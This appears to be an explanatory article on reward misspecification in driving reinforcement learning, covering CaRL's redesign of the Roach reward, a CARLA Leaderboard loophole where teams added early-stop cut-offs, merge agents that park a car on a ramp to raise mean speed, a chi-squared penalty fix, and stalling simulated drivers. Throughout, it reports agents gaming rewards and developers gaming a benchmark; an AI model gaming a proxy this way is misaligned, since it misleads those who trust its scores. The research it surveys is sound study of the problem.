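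Jaeger and colleagues' explanation, that larger mini-batches smooth the optimisation, is a hypothesis they did not test separately. At least two other factors could have contributed. They enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates, so if the total amount of driving stayed the same, the policy got a quarter as many updates. Some agents that had begun to accelerate but not to steer may have needed longer. The Atari settings also leave out a training aid from the original Roach that, among other things, nudged a stuck car towards accelerating.

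The collapse depended on the combination of reward and training settings, since the CaRL agents improved by 17 points with the same training settings. Settings other than batch size could also cause such a drop. When Jaeger and colleagues gave the original Roach the higher Atari learning rate and changed nothing else, its score fell from 22 to 2.

At the usual mini-batch size (left-hand column), the Roach reward did better by 13 points, presumably because its constant feedback on speed and position helps an agent that has little data. Someone who compared the two rewards only at that size would have chosen the flawed one.

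### A reward for distance covered

The CaRL reward replaces the sum with a product:

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step. Each p is a soft penalty, a factor that equals 1 when the car drives well and drops towards 0 when it does not. For example, driving 4 km/h over the speed limit halves the reward, and driving in the opposite lane reduces it to zero. Serious faults such as colliding, running a red light or leaving the road end the episode. T is a further deduction of 1 point for collisions and running red lights, and is 0 otherwise.

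On a 1-kilometre route, a car earns 0.06 points for a step in which it covers 0.6 metres, or 0.03 if it is 4 km/h too fast. It earns nothing while standing still, whatever colour the light is. Waiting through a green light now only delays the rest of the route, and at γ = 0.99 a 40-second delay reduces the value of all later rewards to less than 2 per cent of what it would have been.

Agents early in training also have less reason to stay parked under CaRL. The 1-point deduction for a crash equals the reward for driving 10 metres of a 1-kilometre route, so a car that gets further than that before crashing scores higher than one that never moves. Jaeger and colleagues kept the deduction small for this reason. CaRL also removes the steady reward that a parked car received at red lights under the Roach reward, which had given it a reason not to risk driving.

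They state three principles for the design:

1. The total reward is finite. A route contains 100 percentage points and no more.
2. The reward specifies what to do and leaves out how to do it, so no rule-based planner supplies a desired speed or position.
3. The best possible policy under the reward is also the best under the benchmark's own measure, here the driving score.

CaRL removed the incentive to wait by rewarding only new progress along the route, much as Kelcey had planned to reward his robot at fixed points on its track. The first principle gets too much credit for this fix. If Roach's speed reward simply stopped after 100 points, a car could still collect all of them at a traffic light.

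CaRL does not follow the second principle strictly. One soft penalty reduces the reward in proportion to the car's distance from the nearest lane centre. Jaeger and colleagues say that without it the agent still learned to drive but ignored lanes. Other soft penalties apply to harsh movements and predicted collisions. These penalties are written by hand and reflect opinions about how to drive, but the reward multiplies them with progress, so a parked car cannot earn anything by being smooth and well centred. The third principle has a weakness too, because the driving score it copies can have loopholes.

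With the new reward, larger mini-batches became an advantage because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million samples, or nearly a year of simulated driving, with mini-batches of 16,384. The driving score rose from 31 to 64 on a benchmark of 36 routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long, with staged hazards such as another car running a red light. The starting score was 31 rather than 38 because they had meanwhile changed what the agent sees, which made the task harder to learn from little data.

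The original Roach scored 22 on the same routes, but it trained on only 10 million samples, so the 42-point gap combines the effects of the new reward and of 30 times more data. When both trained on 10 million samples, CaRL's better result was 38 and Roach's was 34, a difference smaller than the variation between Roach's training runs. The main argument for the new reward is therefore that it lets the agent benefit from more data.

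The results also don't show directly whether CaRL fixed the hesitation at green lights. The final agent committed far fewer minimum-speed infractions than Roach, 1.71 against 7.12, but Roach's reward discouraged it from exceeding 22 km/h on roads where other traffic could reach 80. Roach would have been too slow even if it had left every light promptly.

### Other CARLA agents that stood still

The Roach paper contains an earlier case. When Zhang and colleagues trained a plain version of PPO on their reward, it became trapped in a policy where staying still earned the most. They published learning curves from three training runs of this version. They fixed the problem by changing how the agent explored, without changing the reward. When an episode ended because the car was stuck, an extra training term pushed the agent's choices from the last 100 steps towards accelerating. After a collision,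 the term pushed towards slowing down. Drawing the agent's actions from a different probability distribution also helped a good deal, but some runs still collapsed without the extra term. The successful agents drove well under the same reward, so staying still was clearly a local optimum.

Jaeger and colleagues met the same problem with a version of CaRL that they tuned for nuPlan, the simulator based on recorded traffic. They turned the factors for comfort, speed limits and predicted collisions back into separate terms that are added together, because nuPlan's own score adds them. A parked car gets a perfect score on all three. In nuPlan the agent still learned to drive, partly because each scene starts with the car already moving at the recorded human driver's speed. In CARLA the same reward made driving worse, which they attribute to its making standing still attractive. They describe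 these experiments as preliminary and give no scores, so the evidence is weaker than the batch-size comparison, but it suggests that the problem comes from adding such terms and isn't specific to Roach.

*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses a reward that deducts 1 point when the car is more than 2 metres from the centre of its lane. The paper advises against a larger deduction because the car then tends to wait for the episode to run out. This warning seems to be based on experience, but the paper gives no data on how often it happened. The reward also deducts a constant 0.1 points per step to keep the car moving. A parked car loses as much per step as a moving one, so this penalty encourages driving only if driving ends the episode sooner.

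Other papers penalise stalling but do not report that their agents ever stalled. *D'BEAST* (2026) deducts 0.1 points for every decision and another 0.4 if the car is stopped unnecessarily. At five decisions per second, a car loses 2.5 points for each second of a needless stop. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deducts 100 points and ends the episode if a car on a motorway is almost stationary after the first 10 seconds. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) deducts 50 points and ends the drive if the car fails to cover 3 metres in 500 steps. In the last two papers, the penalty for stalling equals the penalty for a collision, so a car that stays parked to avoid crashing loses just as many points. These rules show that designers expect agents to stall, which is weaker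 evidence than a reported case of stalling.

Stalling can also go unnoticed if researchers use the wrong measure. Toromanoff and colleagues counted how many red lights and pedestrians their agents passed without incident, but noted that a car that never moves never runs a red light or hits a pedestrian. They therefore ranked the agents mainly by the share of intersections each crossed.

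## A CARLA benchmark score that rewarded stopping early

Jaeger and colleagues modelled the CaRL reward on CARLA's driving score, which also had a loophole on the long routes of CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, a public competition for driving programs. An agent that made frequent mistakes could score higher by driving a kilometre or two and then stopping permanently. The developers programmed this stop, unlike the waiting at green lights, which agents learned during training.

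### How the driving score works

The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score for a route as R × P. R is the percentage of the route the agent completed. P starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a penalty factor. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the factors.

| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
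| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 0.80 |
| Driving too slowly | 0.70 at worst |

A car that completes 80 per cent of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 33.6. Driving off the road lowers the route completion R instead of the penalty P. The route ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or does nothing for 180 simulated seconds. A parked car therefore loses credit for the rest of the route, but there is no separate penalty for getting stuck.

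Each penalty factor applies to the whole score, so a collision in the tenth kilometre also removes 40 per cent of the points earned in the first nine. CaRL does not have this loophole, because its penalties do not reduce what the agent has already earned.

Leaderboard 2.0 made the problem worse by using much longer routes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) gives average lengths of 8.67 km for its 90 training routes and 12.39 km for its 20 validation routes, with around 100 staged hazards on each route. The routes that decide the competition are secret.

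### Where the score peaks

Suppose that infractions are spread evenly, so that every kilometre multiplies P by the same factor I. An agent that drives a fraction x of a route L kilometres long then scores

S(x) = 100 · x · I^(Lx)

The first x is the credit for distance, and the power of I is the accumulated penalty. The slope of this curve is

S′(x) = 100 · I^(Lx) · (1 + x · L · ln I)

which is zero at

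x = −1 / (L ln I)

Because I is below 1, its logarithm is negative and x is positive. If x is above 1, the score is still rising at the end of the route and the agent should finish.

If I = 0.8, which corresponds to hitting a vehicle about every 2.3 km with no other infractions, the score on a 10.3 km route peaks at about 16 points, 44 per cent of the way along. An agent that drives equally well and finishes the route gets about 10.

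Zimmerlin and colleagues calculate that stopping early raises the expected score when I is below 0.907. The formula gives this threshold for the route length they use, 10.295 km, but would give 0.92 for the 12.39 km average of the validation routes. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the best stopping distance in kilometres is Lx = −1/ln I, which does not depend on the length of the route. Driving another 100 metres adds a tenth to the distance covered after 1 km but only a hundredth after 10 km, while the expected loss from new infractions is the same fraction of the score at both points. Infractions already committed don't change the best distance either, since they reduce the score for stopping and the score for continuing by the same proportion. A developer can therefore exploit the loophole by tracking only the distance driven.

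If hitting vehicles is the only infraction, the threshold is about two collisions per route, whatever the route's length (−1/ln 0.6 ≈ 1.96). An agent that would hit more vehicles than that on the way to the goal scores higher by stopping early. On short routes, only a very bad driver would hit that many.

| Routes | Length | Stopping pays if I is below | Equivalent rate of vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
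| Bench2Drive | 150 m | 0.001 | one per 77 m |
| Longest6 v2 | 1.5 km | 0.51 | one per 770 m |
| Leaderboard 2.0, validation | 12.4 km | 0.92 | one per 6.3 km |

Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short routes with one hazard each. Jaeger and colleagues tested CaRL on another benchmark, Longest6 v2. Their best agent scored 64 and completed 82 per cent of the distance, so it lost only about a fifth of its points to infractions and would have gained nothing by stopping early.

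The formula also shows that better drivers would still score higher if every developer chose the best stopping distance for their own agent. At that distance, P is always 1/e, or about 0.37, so the score is 37 times the stopping distance divided by the route length. The ranking becomes unreliable when some developers use a cut-off and others don't, or when some estimate the best distance more accurately than others.

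### Tests with and without a cut-off

Zimmerlin and colleagues tried this with TransFuser++ (TF++), a neural network that takes in camera images and laser scans and predicts a path and a speed. They estimated I at 0.43 for their agent on the validation routes, which gives a best stopping distance of 1.18 km. Because this was an estimate, they set the target speed to zero after 1.5 km. They ran each agent three times on the 20 validation routes, all in the simulated town Town13. One version of the model had trained on every town, and another had trained without Town13.

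| Agent | Route completed | Average P | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF++, all towns, no cut-off | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| TF++, all towns, with cut-off | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| TF++, Town13 withheld, no cut-off | 50.20% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| TF++, Town13 withheld, with cut-off | 10.91% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

With the cut-off, the first model covered a sixth of the distance and scored five times as much. (The paper elsewhere describes these models as stopping after 1 km, but 11.47 per cent of 12.39 km is 1.4 km, which fits the 1.5 km setting better.) Multiplying the first two columns doesn't give the third because the overall score is an average of the scores for individual routes, according to CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

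The formula correctly predicts that stopping early earns a higher score, but it underestimates both of the first model's scores. With I = 0.43, it predicts about 3.4 points for stopping after 1.5 km and less than 0.1 for driving as far as the uninterrupted model did. Real infractions are not evenly spread, and a few routes with few infractions can raise an average that would otherwise be close to zero. The incentive to stop was therefore somewhat weaker than the formula implies, though still large.

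Only a very good driver would have scored higher by finishing the route. The rule-based program PDM-Lite completed 92 per cent of the distance on the same routes with an average P of 0.44 and scored 40.20. Its I was therefore roughly 0.93 per kilometre, just above the threshold of 0.92.

Zimmerlin and colleagues acknowledge that the extra points from stopping early reflect no improvement in driving, which is what the competition was meant to measure. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, measured 1.65 collisions per kilometre for TF++ on the validation routes. A car that collided that often on a real road should certainly stop, so one could argue that the score was right to favour stopping. But the cut-off takes no account of danger, since it stops the car after the same distance on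 an empty street as in heavy traffic, and it does nothing about the collisions in the first 1.5 km.

### Who decided to stop

TF++ learned by imitating drives that PDM-Lite had produced. The driving score played no part in this training, so the network had no way to learn that stopping would raise the score. The developers added the cut-off as a separate rule, which used the speed sensor to track the distance.

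The winner of the 2024 competition's sensor track, for agents that drive without a detailed map, worked in much the same way. In *CarLLaVA*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a camera-only network that also learned from PDM-Lite's drives. They added a rule that stopped the car after a set distance, but only once the steering angle was close to zero, so that it would not park in the middle of an intersection and get hit by other vehicles, since those collisions also counted in the score they were maximising.

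In both cases, developers clearly exploited a metric and disclosed that they had. Zimmerlin and colleagues argue that the rules forced entrants to stop early to stay competitive, and they proposed a fix in the same paper. Neither case is evidence that a learning agent would find the loophole by itself. An agent trained directly on the driving score over long routes would have an incentive to find it, but neither team trained one.

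Zimmerlin and colleagues also infer that all the good entries stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly", because no entry in their comparison completed more than 18.1 per cent of the secret routes. The inference is reasonable for agents about as capable as TF++, which got much further on the validation routes when nothing stopped it. But UniAD, another learned driving system, completed only 1.42 per cent of the validation routes without any cut-off, presumably because it got stuck or left the route. The other entrants' low completion could have had similar causes.

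### How much the choice of distance mattered

Because the competition routes were secret, Renz and colleagues could only estimate how far CarLLaVA should drive before stopping. They submitted versions with four different cut-off distances to the official server.

| Cut-off | Official driving score |
|---|---|
| 1,300 m | 3.93 |
| 1,800 m | 4.49 |
| 2,100 m | 6.87 |
| 2,400 m | 6.35 |

They conclude that the cut-off strongly affects the final score, but the differences are too large for the cut-off alone to explain. Moving it from 1,800 to 2,100 metres lets the car drive at most one sixth further. Even with no infractions in those extra 300 metres, the score should rise only from 4.49 to about 5.2.

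Most of the jump to 6.87 must have come from something else, probably chance. When the team submitted the 2,100-metre version three times after the competition, it scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3, an average of 5.87. The 2,400-metre version averaged 5.8, practically the same. This fits the formula, under which the score changes little near the best stopping distance. An agent whose best distance is 2.1 km should lose only about a tenth of its score by stopping at 1.3 km.

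The competition results are less certain for the same reason. CarLLaVA's official score of 6.87 beat the 5.18 of second-placed TF++, but its later average was only 0.7 points above TF++'s official score. Zimmerlin and colleagues also found that identical agents could differ by more than 1 point between submissions. Using a cut-off raised TF++'s score on the validation routes by several points, but fine-tuning the distance probably changed it by less than the noise.

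### Two ways to repair the score

Leaderboard 2.1 keeps the product R × P but calculates P differently:

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here n is the number of infractions of each type and c is a coefficient for its severity. Koran and colleagues give coefficients of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.6 for a static object. The first vehicle collision lowers P to 0.59, almost the same as under the old formula, but later ones lower P less than they used to. After five vehicle collisions, P is 0.22, compared with 0.08 under the old formula.

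If infractions are evenly spread, the new score after a fraction x of the route is 100x / (1 + kx), where k is the weighted sum of infractions expected over the full route. The score rises with x for any k, so driving further always helps. It doesn't help a bad driver much, because k is large and the score can never exceed 100/k.

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a different repair, the normalised driving score. It raises each penalty factor to the number of infractions per kilometre instead of the total number. If infractions are spread evenly, the penalty is I however far the car drives, so the score is 100 · x · I and rises in a straight line until the car reaches the goal. Because this change raises scores overall, Zimmerlin and colleagues also multiplied every penalty factor by 0.2 in their tests, which lowered the factor for a vehicle collision from 0.6 to 0.12.

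The table applies each measure to the earlier example, in which a car hits a vehicle every 2.3 km on a 10.3 km route.

| Measure | Stop at 44% | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 2.0 | 16 | 10 |
| Leaderboard 2.1 | 18 | 24 |
| Normalised, original factors | 35 | 80 |
| Normalised, factors multiplied by 0.2 | 17 | 40 |

With either repair, finishing scores higher than stopping early. The third row also shows why the harsher factors are useful, since a car that hits four or five vehicles in 10 km should not score 80 out of 100.

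The repairs rely on the assumption that infractions are evenly spread, and they work less well when a program can predict a particular hazard. Suppose a car has driven 90 per cent of the same route without a fault, and one difficult merge remains. If it stops, it scores 90. If it goes on and hits a vehicle, it scores 60 under Leaderboard 2.0 and 59 under Leaderboard 2.1. Under either version, stopping raises the expected score if the chance of a collision is above roughly one in four. Under the normalised score with the harsher factors, a collision would leave 81 points, so stopping raises the expected score only if the chance is above about 54 per cent. With the original factors it never does, because the car would still score 95 after a collision. Leaderboard 2.1 removes the reward for stopping at a fixed cut-off but still rewards stopping before a hazard near the end of a clean drive.

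The normalised score also has a weakness, because it penalises a single collision too heavily on short routes. One vehicle collision in 150 metres is a rate of 6.7 per kilometre, which would leave only 3 per cent of the points even with the original factors.

### Which measure recent papers use

The CARLA Leaderboard lists version 2.1 as current but keeps the older versions available, and researchers have not settled on one measure. In *SimLingo*, Renz and colleagues report the Leaderboard 2.0 score for CarLLaVA, which they renamed SimLingo-BASE, and state that the model stopped early. The official server closed in June 2024, before they could submit their newer model, so they tested it on Bench2Drive, where the routes are too short for stopping early to improve the score.

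*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses the normalised score for the long validation routes and the ordinary driving score for Longest6 v2 and Bench2Drive. Its agent, which receives the positions of surrounding objects directly from the simulator, gets a normalised score of 28.6, against 61.55 for PDM-Lite. The paper also lists a normalised score of 4.94 for TF++ without a cut-off. Zimmerlin and colleagues' figures for the version with a cut-off imply only about 2, so the normalised score reverses the two versions' order under the ordinary driving score.

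Koran and colleagues used the Leaderboard 2.1 formula and ran their agents without a cut-off. When they added a collision-warning signal to TF++, its average score on the validation routes rose from 4.44 to 5.07. Route completion also rose, from 39 to 42 per cent, so the gain did not come from stopping earlier.

TF++ has at least four published scores for the same 20 validation routes in a town it had not trained on: 1.08 under Leaderboard 2.0, 3.73 under the same rules with a cut-off, 2.12 on the normalised measure and 4.44 under Leaderboard 2.1. The 4.44 comes from a separate set of runs in which the agent completed less of the route, so the formulas don't explain the whole difference. A reader who saw only the 1.08 and the 4.44 could easily conclude that TF++ had become four times better at driving.

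## Traffic agents that stopped to raise an average

Developers chose to make the TF++ and CarLLaVA cars stop early, but a learning agent on a simulated highway merge learned to stop a car without being told to. Its reward was the average speed of all the traffic, and it raised that average by parking a car on the ramp so that no cars on the highway had to slow down.

### The merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained the agent in Flow, the traffic simulator described earlier. Cars drive along a highway while others try to join from an on-ramp. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can but slows down when it gets too close to the car ahead. The rest are automated, and a neural network trained with PPO controls their acceleration.

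For each automated car, the network receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly in front of and behind it. It receives no information about the other traffic, although its reward depends on every car in the simulation.

The true objective was to keep commutes short and avoid unnecessary acceleration, which adds to carbon emissions. The proxy reward replaced commute time with mean speed, which is usually higher when journeys are shorter. When Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, the smaller ones merged the automated car into traffic, slowing the highway cars slightly. The larger ones kept it stopped on the ramp. Mean speed rose because the highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room. Mean commute time also rose because the stopped car never arrived.

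*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports the same result from its own experiments on this merge. In its example, the parked car also blocks the cars behind it, so their commutes never end either.

### Why the blockade scores higher

As an invented example, suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and five on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 25 slow to 18 m/s. If the first ramp car stops for good, the other four wait behind it and the highway cars drive at 25 m/s.

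| | Merge | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 18 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the five ramp cars | 18 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Mean speed (the proxy) | 18 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Time for a highway car to cover 1 km | 56 s | 40 s |
| Time for a ramp car to cover 1 km | 56 s | never arrives |

The blockade scores higher than merging under the proxy, but the mean commute is 92 seconds with the blockade and 56 with merging if the simulation ends after 300 seconds and counts each stranded car as a 300-second commute.

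The two measures give conflicting results because a car's speed cannot fall below zero, but its commute can last indefinitely. If all 25 cars are driving at 25 m/s, each one that stops lowers the mean by 1 m/s, so five stopped cars lower it by 5 m/s, less than the 7 m/s lost by merging. Averaging seconds per metre instead of metres per second would avoid this flaw, since one permanently stopped car would make the average infinite.

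A longer queue would eventually cancel the blockade's benefit. With seven stopped cars the mean speed is 18.5 m/s, still above 18, but with eight it is 17.9. But if the ramp has room for only seven cars, and the simulator adds no more until there is space, the average never includes an eighth.

For the blockade to raise the mean speed, cars must also keep arriving to merge. If only these five cars join the highway and traffic returns to 25 m/s after 20 seconds of disruption, the mean speed over the first minute is about 22.7 m/s with merging and 20 m/s with the blockade.

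The blockade exploits a loophole under the test that Knox and colleagues proposed, because the same traffic earns more reward when the car stays put than when it merges, even if the agent can drive well. The CARLA agent that waited at green lights, by contrast, would have earned more by driving well.

Pan and colleagues tested other flawed rewards on the same merge. One counted speeds only near the merge point, much as a city might monitor its highways but not the side streets where congestion builds up, and it also led to a sharp drop in the true objective. Another kept commute time but gave too little weight to the penalty for acceleration, and they report no such drop. Slightly misweighting the right measures therefore did less harm here than leaving out some of the traffic or measuring the wrong thing.

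Two research groups trained agents that learned the blockade, which is strong evidence that agents can learn it. We can infer little from this about how often it would happen by accident, because Pan and colleagues chose the flawed reward deliberately, and Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that agents would exploit the proxy unless something prevented it.

### Looking for the blockade in the agent's actions

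A city may not be able to measure every driver's commute, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without using the true objective. They started with a small network that they knew drove acceptably. Their detectors compared the accelerations that this trusted network and an unknown one would choose in the same situations, and flagged large differences.

The researchers tested the detectors on 23 networks trained for mean speed, seven of which one researcher had labelled as problematic. Two detectors averaged the difference over a whole drive. Given one problematic and one acceptable network, these gave the problematic one the higher warning score only 53 and 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A third detector used the range of the differences and reached 71 per cent.

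Even the best of these would be a poor safeguard on this merge. A simpler check is to count the stopped cars. In the invented example, the blockade gives a higher mean speed but leaves one fifth of the cars stationary, whereas none are stationary if the ramp cars merge.

### A penalty for unfamiliar driving

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a fix that keeps the flawed reward but discourages the agent from driving in unfamiliar ways. The fix starts from a base policy, an existing way of driving that is acceptable but could be better. For the merge, the base policy was a network they trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model.

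They call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Mean speed meets this definition on the merge because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when cars drive roughly as people do. People hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so the two measures almost never diverge under the base policy.

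They define reward hacking as a policy trained on such a proxy achieving a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is precise, but it excludes some behaviour that most people would call gaming. For example, an agent that blocked the ramp for a minute at a time would be exploiting the proxy, but it would not count as reward hacking if it otherwise smoothed the traffic so well that the average commute was shorter than with human drivers.

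The definition also depends heavily on the choice of base policy. Pan and colleagues found that mean speed correlated negatively with the true reward on the merge across drives by their own learning agents. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation across individual moments of human-like driving. If the learning agents were the base policy, mean speed might not count as a proxy.

The repair relies on a theorem about how far a policy can depart from the base policy before the proxy becomes unreliable. It uses the occupancy measure, written μ, which is the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps discounted. The difference between the new policy and the base policy is

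χ² = Σ μ_new² / μ_base − 1

where the sum runs over all combinations of situation and action. It is zero if the two policies spend their time identically, and it becomes very large if the new policy often does something that the base policy almost never does. The theorem is

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under that policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved.

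A simplified calculation shows how this works for the blockade. Suppose r is 0.8, the base policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time stopped on the ramp, and the new policy differs only in how much time it spends stopped there. The last column gives the square-root term, which is the number of standard deviations by which the proxy reward must rise before the theorem guarantees any improvement.

| Time spent stopped on the ramp | χ² | Proxy gain needed |
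|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (same as the base policy) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 809 | 17 |

A policy can double a rare habit with almost no penalty, but one that parks for most of the drive would need an enormous gain in mean speed to offset its own. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The theorem suggests setting λ to σ_proxy × √(1 − r²), so a proxy that tracks the true reward closely needs only a weak penalty.

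Nobody can calculate χ² directly for a task of this size, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second neural network that learns to tell the agent's driving from the base policy's. In each round of training, they collect new drives from both policies, update this network, and reduce the agent's reward wherever its driving looks unlike the base policy's. They then use PPO to train the agent on the adjusted reward.

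### How well the repair worked on the merge

The table gives the true reward, based on commute time, in thousands of points. All values are negative, so closer to zero is better. For the penalised versions, it shows the result for the best coefficient tested. Each trained result is the median of five runs.

| How the policy was produced | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on mean speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
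| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Mean speed, penalty on choice of action only | −1.29 |
| Mean speed, penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the agent did about 25 times worse than the base policy. With the full penalty, it did about twice as well, and closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. Mean speed was evidently still a useful reward once the agent no longer benefited from the blockade.

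The penalty in the third row is easier to compute because it compares only how the two policies would act in a given situation. Chatbot developers commonly use this kind of penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a penalty cannot offer a similar guarantee in general, because a small change in action at one point can lead to very different situations later. On the merge, though, it did nearly as well as the full version.

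The strength of the penalty mattered more. These are the results for the full penalty at five strengths, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Coefficient λ | True reward, thousands |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54.35 ± 2.81 |
| 0.00002 | −1.35 ± 30.28 |
| 0.00004 | −1.15 ± 0.06 |
| 0.0001 | −1.38 ± 0.29 |
| 0.0002 | −1.85 ± 0.29 |

The weakest penalty barely helped. At twice that strength, the median run was good, but the huge standard deviation means that some runs still failed badly. As the penalty increased beyond its best value, the agent's results moved back towards those of the base policy. A designer who is unsure of the right strength should therefore err towards a stronger penalty, since on the merge too strong a penalty reduced performance somewhat but prevented the severe failures.

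Laidlaw and colleagues identified the best coefficient by comparing true rewards, which a designer who needs this method may be unable to measure. Using the theorem's formula instead requires an estimate of r, which also takes some measurements of the true reward. Measuring it during ordinary driving might be enough, for instance by recording a sample of real commutes, because r concerns only the base policy. The method is unnecessary for the merge itself, because the simulator can calculate commute times and training on them directly gave a better result.

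The method also needs a reasonably good base policy. The theorem does not apply to a policy that does things the base policy never does, and it does not guarantee that training will find an improvement. The penalty would discourage useful new behavior as well as harmful behavior like the blockade, including leaving gaps that no human driver would leave, which might calm traffic.

Finally, the second network has to recognise unfamiliar driving accurately. Its estimates occasionally became so large that training broke down, so Laidlaw and colleagues capped the points it could add or subtract. The results changed little when they made the cap ten times larger or smaller.

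### Simulated drivers that stalled on request

A more recent case involves agents that developers use to test self-driving cars. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a model that generates eight seconds of movement for up to 128 road users from about one second of recorded traffic. An engineer can ask for particular behaviour, such as more caution or gentler acceleration, to see how a self-driving car responds.

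The model learns by imitating recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, not by trial and error. Each recording is labelled with four returns, one each for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. An engineer steers an agent by requesting a higher value for one of these returns. The model then predicts the agent's movement with and without the request and multiplies the difference by 2.5.

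Despite its name, the speed return is higher when the agent moves more slowly. At each step, it subtracts one penalty for the agent's speed and another for how fast the agent turns. An engineer who requests a higher speed return presumably wants a slower driver, but an agent that stops scores higher than one that drives slowly.

Lu and colleagues found that an early version of their model raised the return in this way. They noticed because they also measured two things besides the return, the stall fraction and the steered agents' mean speed as a percentage of the speed in the recordings. The stall fraction is the proportion of agents that moved less than 0.1 metres per step, which is below 1 m/s at ten steps per second.

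| Under speed steering | Early version | Longer training, old safety labels | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 40,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Gain in speed return | 51.3 | 9.5 | 8.15 |
| Stall fraction | 75.9% | 65.4% | 65.1% |
| Mean speed, share of recorded | 61% | 94% | 94.7% |

The early version responded to steering about six times as strongly as the final model when judged by the return alone. But on the other two measures, its agents had lost 39 per cent of their recorded speed, and three quarters of them were stalled.

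The 75.9 per cent has to be compared with the stall fraction without steering, because most agents in these scenes barely move anyway. About 63 per cent of the final model's agents were stalled without steering, presumably because the recordings contain many parked and waiting vehicles, and speed steering raised that figure by only 2.1 percentage points. If the early version had a similar stall fraction without steering, then steering stalled roughly another 13 per cent of its agents. The drop in mean speed is therefore clearer evidence of a problem than the stall fraction.

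On the merge, mean speed was the reward, and many fast cars could keep it high even if a few stopped. Here it helped to reveal agents that had stopped, because the model was not being steered towards a higher mean speed and because Lu and colleagues compared its mean speed with that of recorded driving.

They present their new way of labelling safety as a fix for the failures of earlier versions, but the middle column suggests that it did not stop the stalling. The old method gave a safety label only to agents within 5 metres of another road user or 6 seconds of a collision. The new one labels every agent and makes the risk decrease smoothly with distance and time. After 200,000 training steps, a model with the old labels stalled barely more often than the final one. That model also improved on the early version in how it used the map and how it sampled starting points during training. Longer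 training or either of these changes could explain why the stalling went away.

The new labels did help with safety steering. With the old labels, the longer-trained model's safety return rose by 0.21 (standard deviation 0.22), so there may have been no real effect. With the new labels, the final model's rose by 0.66 (standard deviation 0.10). Lu and colleagues warn against comparing the two increases directly, since the labels cover different agents. They also checked that the safer agents had not simply stopped. Safety steering raised the stall fraction by 0.9 percentage points, and the agents kept 97.9 per cent of their recorded speed.

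None of these changes altered the speed return, which is still highest for an agent that stands still. When Lu and colleagues made the steering request five times stronger, the final model's speed return increased by 14.10 instead of 8.15. Stalling increased by 4.6 percentage points instead of 2.1, and mean speed fell to 89.1 per cent of the recorded value. They therefore report their main results at the weaker setting.

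## Racing agents that exploited physics, walls and contact

Racing agents are rewarded for going fast. One unwanted behaviour they learn is slaloming, in which the car's wheels flick from full left to full right and back many times in a row. In some simulators this carries no penalty, but a real car steered this way weaves down the track.

### Steering from one limit to the other

Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026) trained a racing agent in a simulator and then ran it on a one-tenth-scale car (*Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*). The agent receives 170 distance readings from the area in front of it and controls the steering and throttle, but has no brake. Earlier agents of this kind had lapped quickly in simulation but weaved from side to side on physical cars.

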